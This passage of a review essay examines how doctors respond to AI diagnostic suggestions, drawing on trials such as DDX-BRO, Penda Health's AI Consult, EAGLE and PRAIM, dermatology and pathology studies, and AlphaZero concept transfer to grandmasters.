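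People had no easy way to do better, because they saw an objection to the first model's answer every time, and it was usually mistaken. The researchers had picked only reviews on which the two models disagreed. The first model was wrong about 8 of them, and the second was wrong about the other 12.

Counterarguments are also easy to produce. Reingold and colleagues trained small models with one review deliberately mislabelled, to test whether they would argue for the wrong label. With 320 training reviews, the models did so 91% of the time and were still 84% accurate on other reviews. A language model could probably write a case against almost any diagnosis just as easily. The existence of such a case is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis, and its value to a doctor depends on the quality of the evidence it contains.

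### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI has the best result of the designs that show alternatives, because Le, Miller and colleagues found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI. But the participants weren't doctors diagnosing patients, so the result doesn't show whether evaluative AI would work in a clinic.

Warren and colleagues offer some reassurance about Miller's worry that people might ignore the evidence, although their system did give its own verdict. They asked 208 lay participants to check factual claims with help from the language model Qwen2.5-14B. Participants could also open two documents with evidence by clicking on the same screen. They named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations,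 while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the evidence.

In early test sessions without a time limit, some people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. In response, the researchers limited people to five minutes per claim and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. People apparently do read evidence when they have time and it is in front of them. A doctor in an emergency department may not have five minutes or a screen that puts the evidence one click away.

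### Fewer errors to catch

All of these remedies make people more sceptical, and scepticism helps less when the advice is better. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the net gain is about one point. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 69% to 65%. By this rough estimate, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

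These figures are rough, because the 5-point loss is inferred from rounded averages and could be due to chance. People might also learn to question a better system less often. An average also counts all errors equally, whereas a hospital could reasonably accept slightly lower overall accuracy if it missed fewer clots.

An AI system could also show an alternative only when there is a specific reason to doubt the first suggestion. In Reingold and colleagues' full test set, the two models disagreed on only 10% of reviews. Showing an alternative only in those cases would leave most of the system's good advice unchallenged. But it would give no warning of errors that both models made, and people might take the absence of a warning as confirmation, much as Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians may have assumed that a disease was absent when the AI output did not mention it.

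## Studies in routine care

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided when doctors saw the AI's advice, and no real patient's care depended on how the doctors responded. In a clinic, a doctor may skip the advice because other patients are waiting, and a correct alternative diagnosis helps the patient only if someone orders the test for it. Studies in routine care can count those tests, but they rarely record what the doctor suspected before seeing the advice.

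### A list of diagnoses in four emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports DDX-BRO, a trial of Isabel Pro in four Swiss emergency departments. Isabel Pro is a version of the reminder program described earlier.

The departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel, six in all, and the researchers randomly assigned each department to a sequence. The patients were adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. These symptoms have many possible causes and no agreed set of tests, so a list ought to be useful. During the Isabel periods, a junior doctor took the history, examined the patient, entered the findings and read the list before deciding on further tests. In all six periods, the junior doctor discussed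 every case with a senior doctor.

The researchers needed an outcome they could measure for every patient, so they combined four signs that a diagnosis may have gone wrong. Patients counted as having a bad outcome if they died, sought unplanned medical care or received a different diagnosis within 14 days, or if they moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. This happened to 100 of 559 patients in the Isabel periods and 119 of 645 in the others, or 18% in both groups. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

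That interval is compatible with a rate from about 14% to 23% with Isabel, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 12% to 7%, which is a large effect to expect from a list of suggested diagnoses.

The outcome also includes many events that no list could prevent, since people go back to a doctor for many reasons. Senior emergency doctors reviewed the records of 50 patients with a bad outcome and 50 without, and found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. If those shares hold for the whole trial, about 10% of patients had both a bad outcome and a missed opportunity. Even if Isabel had prevented a fifth of those bad outcomes, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two percentage points, too little for a trial of 1,204 patients to detect reliably.

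The part of the outcome closest to diagnosis favoured Isabel. The diagnosis changed within 14 days for 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without it, though the difference could be due to chance. More patients had unplanned care within a week with Isabel (10%) than without it (7%). That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers compared so many outcomes that one such result isn't surprising.

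### What the doctors did with Isabel's list

Doctors consulted the program for all but 40 of the 559 patients, partly because study nurses reminded them at least twice if necessary. Excluding those 40 patients didn't change the conclusion. There is little sign that the program's list affected what the doctors did next.

| | With Isabel | Without Isabel |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge record names only one diagnosis | 79% | 78% |
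| CT scan | 40% | 38% |
| Ultrasound | 46% | 48% |
| X-ray | 12% | 13% |
| MRI scan | 4% | 3% |
| Urine test | 62% | 66% |
| Sputum test | 25% | 19% |

After adjustment, all the differences in testing could be due to chance. Costs and time in the department were also about the same. These results are somewhat reassuring, because one concern raised in the trial's protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* (Marcin, Hautz and colleagues, 2023), was that a long list of suggested diagnoses would lead to many unnecessary scans.

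The number of diagnoses in the discharge record is a weak measure of what doctors considered. A doctor could consider embolism, rule it out with a scan and leave it off the record. But if doctors had often done that, there should have been more scans, unless the list prevented as many scans as it prompted.

The researchers collected data on how often Isabel's list contained the diagnosis that patients had on day 14, but left this figure for a separate publication. They also didn't report what doctors suspected before they read the list. The result could therefore mean that Isabel listed the wrong diseases, or that it listed the right ones but doctors dismissed them or had already thought of them. An earlier review put the program's accuracy at 89%, mostly from studies that applied such programs to past cases, so its lists were probably of some use. But, as with QMR, the lists depended on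 which findings the doctors entered.

Hautz and colleagues suggest that these programs look better in vignette studies than in practice because doctors working from a written case can only make mistakes in reasoning. Emergency doctors can also fail to ask the right question or miss a sign, often while treating several patients at once. The discussion with a senior doctor may also have caught errors that Isabel would otherwise have caught.

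### Choosing a diagnosis from the AI's list

A much larger study appears to show doctors routinely using the lower entries on a list. Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, reviewed 102,059 online consultations held in the United States between October 2022 and January 2023. Patients first answered questions from an AI system made by K Health. A clinician then read the system's list of possible diagnoses and a summary of the answers, communicated with the patient and made a diagnosis. The list had up to five entries, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Achieves High Diagnostic Accuracy in Virtual Primary Care Setting*.

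Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the system's list in 84.2% of consultations. They chose the first suggestion in 60.9% of consultations and a lower-ranked one in 23.3%, or almost 24,000. When they didn't choose the first suggestion, they chose another from the list about 60% of the time.

Those figures measure how often clinicians agreed with the system, not whether it influenced them. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, when family doctors couldn't see the assistant's leading suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 55% of consultations. That isn't far below 61%, although the patients and systems were different. The K Health clinicians always saw the list, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed with it if they hadn't seen it.

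The figures don't establish accuracy either. In their systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) point out that a clinician who has read the list isn't an independent check on it. If the clinician adopts a wrong suggestion, the case counts as agreement.

The same review describes a smaller study of 461 online urgent care visits, in which the AI's initial recommendations matched the physician's final ones 56.8% of the time. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The study didn't establish whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so it doesn't show that they rejected better advice. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the researchers left out visits in which the system's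 confidence was low.

To measure an AI system's influence, researchers need to run it for a comparison group without showing its output. A chain of clinics in Kenya did this.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. They treat patients of all ages.

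The first version of Penda's AI tool, called AI Consult, ran only when the clinician pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with monthly use rising from 4% to 47%. Clinicians tended to ask for help with difficult cases and skip it when a case looked familiar, so the tool couldn't correct those who were confident and wrong.

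The clinicians could choose between several kinds of answer. The long one covered possible diagnoses, gaps in the history, tests and treatment over several paragraphs. After clinicians complained that the answers were too long, Penda added a summary of at most one paragraph, focused on what to do next. The summary accounted for 61% of requests and the long answer for 15%. By September, fewer than one in ten visits with AI used only the long answer. This was not a randomised comparison, and clinicians may have preferred the summary only because it was quicker to read. Even so, busy clinicians may often not read an explained list of diagnoses.

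The second version, introduced in January 2025, automatically sent the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finished a field in the patient's electronic record. A green tick meant the model had found no problem. A yellow bell meant moderate concern, and the clinician could decide whether to open it. A red alert popped up with a reason and a suggested action. The clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but could then leave everything unchanged.

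These alerts covered history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The Penda clinicians' responses are therefore evidence of how clinicians handle specific criticism from an AI, and only partly of how they handle alternative diagnoses.

### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had the second version with those who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

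For clinicians without the tool, the system ran without showing its output, which Penda calls shadow mode. Researchers could therefore count the visits "left in red" in both groups, meaning those where the model's last rating of at least one part of the visit was still red.

At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and thought most were good. They also found that the system was often too slow to be useful, and fixed the delay. Then they appointed respected colleagues as champions, coached individual clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

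In the comparison group, where the alerts were silent, 45 to 50% of visits began in red but only 40% ended that way, presumably because clinicians added missing details during the visit. A study that simply counted corrections, without a shadow mode for comparison, might have credited the AI with such improvements.

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts to begin with. The share of their visits that began in red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's hardly changed. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the alerts, but this measure can't show whether they learned medicine or learned to write notes that set off fewer alerts.

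In a better test, 108 outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. During the main part of the study, after the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. During the first month, the reduction was 6% and could be due to chance.

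The physicians judged the written record without seeing the patient. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a diagnosis may look more correct when it is better documented. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Both problems make the size of the benefit uncertain, though disagreement between raters would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one.

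The alerts were informative but often wrong. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended in red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green. By their standards, a clinician who left a red diagnosis unchanged was therefore right slightly more than half the time.

Two deaths during the study illustrate how much depends on clinicians seeing an alert and acting on it. In the comparison group, where clinicians weren't shown the system's alerts, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after several red alerts had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen. The second death happened early in the study, when alerts didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

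Over 60% of patients didn't answer a follow-up call after eight days. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The later trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the same tool in the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited in the debate about autonomous AI. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

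Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers had hoped to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. They mention simulations suggesting that detecting a modest effect on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

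The notes improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. The tool didn't help clinicians find more cases of high blood pressure or child malnutrition, which are typical additional findings in patients who came for another reason.

The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts in detail, which gives the best available picture of what clinicians do with this kind of advice:

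| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed it fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician didn't follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's response justified, in the physicians' view | 284 |
| Clinician's response not justified | 716 |

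At most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses were outright rejections. In the remaining cases, at least 484, clinicians followed the advice at least partly. They may have done the easy part, such as adding a detail to the notes, and left out the part that mattered, but the published totals don't show which part they left out. A study that recorded only whether a clinician "accepted" an alert would have counted most of these cases as successes.

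The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study included coaching and comparisons between colleagues. That might explain why so few clinicians followed the advice in full. It also makes the trial a better guide to what would happen in a clinic that introduced the system without such measures.

### Alerts that call for one particular test

Unlike AI Consult, which could comment on almost anything, the systems in two large studies each flag one disease and leave the clinician with one obvious next step.

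The first is the EAGLE trial, which Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and a low value means the heart is weak. An echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) can measure it. The AI system instead looked for signs of low ejection fraction in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that patients were having anyway.

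In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to receive an AI system's results or to work as usual. None of the 22,641 patients had known heart failure. The system flagged about 6% of them. Among flagged patients, 49.6% had an echocardiogram within the study period when their clinicians could see the result, compared with 38.1% when their clinicians couldn't. Clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of flagged patients in the first group and 14.5% in the second.

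Even when the alert was visible, just over half the flagged patients didn't get an ultrasound scan, and most of those who did would probably have had one anyway. For every 100 flagged patients, the alert led to between 11 and 12 extra scans and five extra diagnoses. That is a high yield for ultrasound, which clinicians should be willing to order even when the chance of disease is low. It also suggests that they could safely have ordered more scans.

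*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, PRAIM, which took place in Germany's breast cancer screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, and each could choose whether to use the AI system. If a radiologist judged the images normal but the system classified them as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept the alert or keep the original reading. This is close to the warning design that Miller suggested.

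The table shows what happened after the alerts in both studies, from the first test to confirmed disease. The EAGLE counts after the first row are calculated from rounded percentages.

| | EAGLE, result shown | EAGLE, result hidden | PRAIM, AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People examined | 11,573 | 11,068 | 260,739 |
| Flagged by the system | about 690 | about 660 | 3,959 |
| Alert accepted by the radiologist | | | 1,077 |
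| Had the follow-up test or recall | about 340 | about 250 | 541 |
| Disease confirmed | about 135 | about 95 | 204 |

In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 27% of the alerts. Half of the accepted alerts led to a recall for further tests, and 38% of those recalls found cancer. Overall, about one alert in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis.

We can't tell from these counts how often the radiologists were right to reject the other 2,882 alerts, because women whose alerts were rejected didn't usually have further tests. Most alerts were false alarms, but if even 2% of the rejected ones were for women who had cancer, the radiologists would have dismissed about 58 cancers that the system had flagged.

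Without the alert, the second radiologist might still have spotted the cancer in some of the 204 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments didn't remove. Still, the 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for much of the difference in detection.

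### Why the alerts seem to have done better than the list

The format of the suggestions may well matter, but these studies are poor evidence that single alerts work in real clinics and lists fail, because the studies differ in so many other ways.

The size of the studies explains much of the difference in their results. In EAGLE, the alerts raised the share of all patients who received a diagnosis of low ejection fraction from 1.6% to 2.1%. An effect of that size in DDX-BRO would have meant about three extra patients with the right diagnosis among the 559 in the Isabel group, which is too few to detect. The outcome measured in EAGLE and PRAIM was also confirmed cases of the target disease, while DDX-BRO used a mixture of events that often had nothing to do with diagnosis. When Agweyu and colleagues tested alerts against a similarly broad outcome, they didn't find a clear benefit either.

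The alerts in EAGLE and PRAIM also gave clinicians information they were unlikely to have. For example, few family doctors can detect a weak heart from an electrocardiogram that looks ordinary. Isabel worked only from what the doctor had typed in, so its list of diagnoses could remind the doctor of a forgotten disease but couldn't add new findings about the patient.

The EAGLE alert concerned an additional finding, so family doctors could act on it without giving up a diagnosis. Radiologists in PRAIM had to reconsider a decision they had just made, which is more like considering an alternative diagnosis. They rejected nearly three quarters of the alerts, but most of those alerts were probably wrong, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how stubborn the radiologists were.

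Single alerts were also rare. The radiology system interrupted radiologists in 1.5% of examinations, and the system in EAGLE flagged 6% of patients, whereas nearly half of the visits at Penda began with a red alert. In DDX-BRO, emergency doctors were supposed to read Isabel's list for every eligible patient, including those they had already diagnosed correctly. Doctors might have taken more notice of Isabel if it had appeared only when it had strong evidence for a dangerous disease they hadn't mentioned.

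None of these studies showed clinicians the same suggestion both in a list of diagnoses and as an alert. A trial could do that fairly cheaply by running one system in the background for every patient and randomly assigning doctors to see its full list, only an alert such as "possible pulmonary embolism: consider a CT scan", or nothing. If the researchers also recorded each doctor's working diagnosis before the display appeared, they could count how many correct alternatives the doctors had already thought of, how many they saw and rejected, and how many led to a scan.

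## Studies of experts using AI beyond what they already know

Every emergency doctor knows what a pulmonary embolism is, so an AI system that suggests one only reminds them of it. But a system can also suggest something the doctor doesn't know. It might give a family doctor the name of a skin disease that few people except dermatologists recognise, or show a pathologist a pattern in cancer tissue that has no name in the textbooks. If either doctor later recognised the same thing without the system, they would have learned from its suggestion as well as followed it.

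### Skin diseases, with and without specialist training

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. For each photograph, the doctor typed up to three diagnoses. If the system's diagnosis wasn't among them, it appeared on the screen, and the doctor could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. Miller suggested a similar design, in which the system shows its diagnosis only when it differs from the doctor's.

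The system was an image classifier that was right 47% of the time. Some doctors, chosen at random, instead got a simulated system that was right 84% of the time because the researchers had corrected most of the classifier's mistakes. The table shows results with the real classifier for the eight main diseases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis first, before the suggestion | 27% | 13% |
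| Right diagnosis first, after it | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, before | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, after | 60% | 47% |

The dermatologists' scores look poor, but they had a single photograph and couldn't ask the patient anything.

The suggestions improved both groups' full lists of possible diagnoses far more than their top diagnosis. When the classifier suggested a correct diagnosis that the doctors had missed, both groups added it to their lists roughly three quarters of the time but put it first only a quarter to a third of the time. These estimates assume that the classifier was about as accurate on the photographs the doctors got wrong as on the rest.

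Even that choice depended on the screen layout. The researchers reversed the order of the three buttons for some doctors. When the button for putting the suggestion first was at the bottom, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. Their first diagnoses were also less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care doctors. The order of the buttons therefore affected the accuracy of first diagnoses about as much as the classifier did. A doctor who puts a suggestion second instead of first may not have a strong view about which diagnosis is more likely.

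### Most to gain, least able to judge

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of first diagnoses fell by only 1.2 points among both dermatologists and primary care doctors, which could be due to chance. But primary care doctors started with fewer right diagnoses. If they started out right as often on these photographs as on the others, 1.2 points is about 9% of their right first diagnoses, compared with about 4% for dermatologists. When all three of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists ranked a wrong suggestion first 10% of the time and primary care doctors 14%. These differences are small but consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that more expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

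The suggestions also made the lists longer. Both groups ended up with about one extra wrong diagnosis for every five or six photographs.

The results for different skin tones give clearer evidence that primary care doctors struggled to judge the classifier's suggestions. Before seeing a suggestion, doctors of all kinds were about four points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The classifier widened this gap by about five points among primary care doctors, even though it was about equally accurate on both skin tones. They still seem to have been more accurate on dark skin with the classifier than without it, but they improved less than they did on light skin. The gap did not clearly widen among dermatologists.

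Groh and colleagues suggest that doctors need to know which diagnoses they can rule out to use a suggestion well, and that generalists know less about this for dark skin. Lyme disease, for instance, typically causes a red or pink ring on light skin but may look brown, purple or off-white on darker skin. A doctor who has seen only pink rings may reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease. This explanation fits the finding that primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin even before they saw the suggestion. If it's right, testing a system's accuracy in each group of patients isn't enough to show that the system will help those groups equally.

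A generalist who can't judge whether an AI's suggestion is right may still be able to act on it by referring the patient. The primary care doctors said they would send 28% of the patients to a dermatologist and 7% for a biopsy. But they answered before they saw the classifier's diagnosis, so the experiment didn't test whether suggesting skin lymphoma, for example, would have led to more referrals.

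Another approach is to give generalists the means to check an AI's suggestions. *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives*, a study from Kenya, describes a World Health Organization app for neglected tropical skin diseases. The app generates possible diagnoses from a photograph and provides pictures, signs and treatment advice for each condition. A health worker who gets an unexpected suggestion of leprosy can compare the patient with those pictures before deciding what to do.

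### Cancer cells beside fat

A dermatologist could have told the family doctor the answer for skin diseases, but Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) looked for something that specialists might not know either. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, they used 3,652 cases of colorectal cancer to develop a model that predicts from microscope slides which patients would die of the disease. They gave it the patients' survival times but did not specify what to look for in the tissue.

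Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the patient's age and how far the tumour has spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores. The scores apparently depended mostly on something else. To identify it, the researchers cut the slides into small square patches and used a second model, trained on ordinary photographs, to sort a sample of 100,000 patches into 200 groups by appearance. They then measured what share of each tumour belonged to each group. These 200 measurements together explained 73 to 80% of the variation in the scores.

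One group of patches had by far the highest risk scores. These patches showed small clumps of moderately or highly abnormal cancer cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature. They measured the feature by computer in two sets of patients held back for testing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the feature alone predicted five-year survival with scores of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as good as the whole model's 0.70 and 0.69.

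The researchers then tested whether people could learn to see the feature. Five people studied 50 examples, half typical and half chosen at random from the group. They practised on 50 more patches, were told the answers afterwards, and then classified 200 new patches, half of which had the feature. The two pathologists got 87% and 90.5% right, and the three people who weren't anatomical pathologists got 90%, 93% and 95.5%.

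These scores show that the pattern is easy to teach, but they probably overstate how well pathologists would do in practice. All five people tested were co-authors of the paper, so they may already have been familiar with the feature. The scores also measure agreement with the computer's grouping, not how well the answers predict anything about a patient. And half the test patches had the feature, probably a far higher share than on a typical slide. If only 5 in 100 patches had it, and a pathologist misjudged 10% of the patches with the feature and 10% of those without it, the pathologist would mark about 14 patches as having it, and nine or ten of those would be wrong.

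*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that a later study confirmed that pathologists can learn to score the feature and that it predicts how patients fare.

The same paper reports that pathologists had independently described a strikingly similar sign, called SARIFA, in which cancer cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them. This is good evidence that the pattern is real and not a quirk of one model or one hospital's slides. It also shows that experts could find the pattern without AI.

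### What a model can see in a retina

Researchers sometimes know that a model has found something but not what it is. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. The model identified the person's recorded sex correctly in 86.5% of test photographs from the same source and 78.6% of those from a specialist eye clinic. Ophthalmologists had no known signs of sex to look for in such photographs. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they do no better than chance at this task.

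Doctors don't need to identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which makes the task a useful test of learning. The correct answer is on record, and the doctors start with no skill at the task, so any improvement after training would have to come from the training.

First, however, someone has to identify what the model is detecting so that a person can look for it. In the clinic results, the model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the spot responsible for the sharpest vision. The researchers take this as a sign that the fovea matters to the model. It may, but the model could also have done worse simply because diseased eyes look unlike most of the eyes it trained on. Even if the fovea is the right place, an ophthalmologist would still need to know what to look for there.

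Wulczyn and colleagues got past this step by sorting patches into groups that people could look at and describe. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar attempt by Yamashita and colleagues to identify retinal features that people could use to tell the sexes apart.

### A pattern worth testing and an established cause

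A pattern can be visible, teachable and predictive without having anything to do with the disease. Suppose a model learns to predict pulmonary embolism from chest X-rays, and researchers discover that it relies on a faint band along the edge of the image. Doctors could quickly learn to spot the band. But if the band comes from the portable machine that the hospital uses for patients too ill to leave their beds, it shows only which patients were X-rayed on that machine, and it would stop predicting embolism once the hospital replaced the machine.

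The tumour-adipose feature has passed several checks that the band would fail. It predicted survival in patients whose slides hadn't been used to find it. It also predicted survival among tumours that had reached the same recorded depth, so it wasn't just another measure of depth, as one might suspect because there is fat outside the bowel wall. All of those patients came from one Austrian institute, but *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* has since examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups. Direct contact between tumour and fat was more common among patients whom a model had rated high-risk.

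None of this shows that the fat makes the cancer worse. Wulczyn and colleagues mention that it might, but also that the feature may reflect obesity, inflammatory bowel disease or a tumour with a ragged, invasive edge. In the last case, aggressive growth would bring the tumour into contact with fat, and interfering with the fat might not help. Researchers have since linked SARIFA to tumours that depend on fat metabolism, which makes a causal role for the fat more plausible. To establish that role, they would have to change how tumours use fat and see whether the cancer behaved differently.

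Doctors could use a reliable sign of high risk, even without knowing its cause, to help decide which patients should have chemotherapy after surgery. That choice is difficult in stage II disease because only a small subset of patients benefits. But a high risk of dying doesn't necessarily mean that chemotherapy would help, and only a study comparing treated and untreated patients with the feature could show whether it does. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis of studies of the human-described sign, notes that all of them looked back at past cases. The feature is well supported as a predictor, but its value for choosing treatment is still a hypothesis.

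Other proposals from models are at an earlier stage. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used machine-learned tissue features to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. In patients from a different institution, the features added information beyond the known risk factors. The study of diabetic eyes suggests that diabetic retinopathy may bring out extra differences between men and women, because its model predicted sex as well as some earlier models despite being trained on fewer photographs. The idea is interesting, but the evidence is thin because a better training method could produce the same result.

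### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most ambitious attempt to teach experts something new was in chess. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it had nonetheless developed many human chess ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people didn't already have.

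They worked from the program's internal activity, the long list of numbers its network computes for each position:

1. For a given position, they took the line of play AlphaZero preferred and several lines it considered worse.
2. They recorded the internal activity at each position along those lines.
3. They searched for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line a higher score than the worse lines at every step. The score is v · z, where z is the internal activity. To keep the idea simple, they chose the v whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.
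4. They found other positions in which the same weights separated the preferred line from a worse one. These became puzzles that illustrated the idea.

This produced far too many candidates, some of them familiar and some useful in only one position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each idea to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time on that idea's puzzles. They kept only the ideas that the early version could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27% of the remainder because patterns from grandmasters' games described those ideas about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates were left.

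In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king slightly exposed, which allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced.

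Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. They got no verbal explanation and no names for the ideas. The researchers counted a solution as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
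| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but if the change on each idea was a whole number of puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with 0.12.

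It's less certain what the grandmasters learned. They may have learned 13 separate ideas, or one general lesson, that the answer to these puzzles was usually a move that looked wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. If they had improved just as much, the general lesson would be the better explanation.

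Still, the grandmasters solved the final puzzles without AlphaZero, while few of the medical experiments ended by testing doctors without AI. The study doesn't show whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a tournament.

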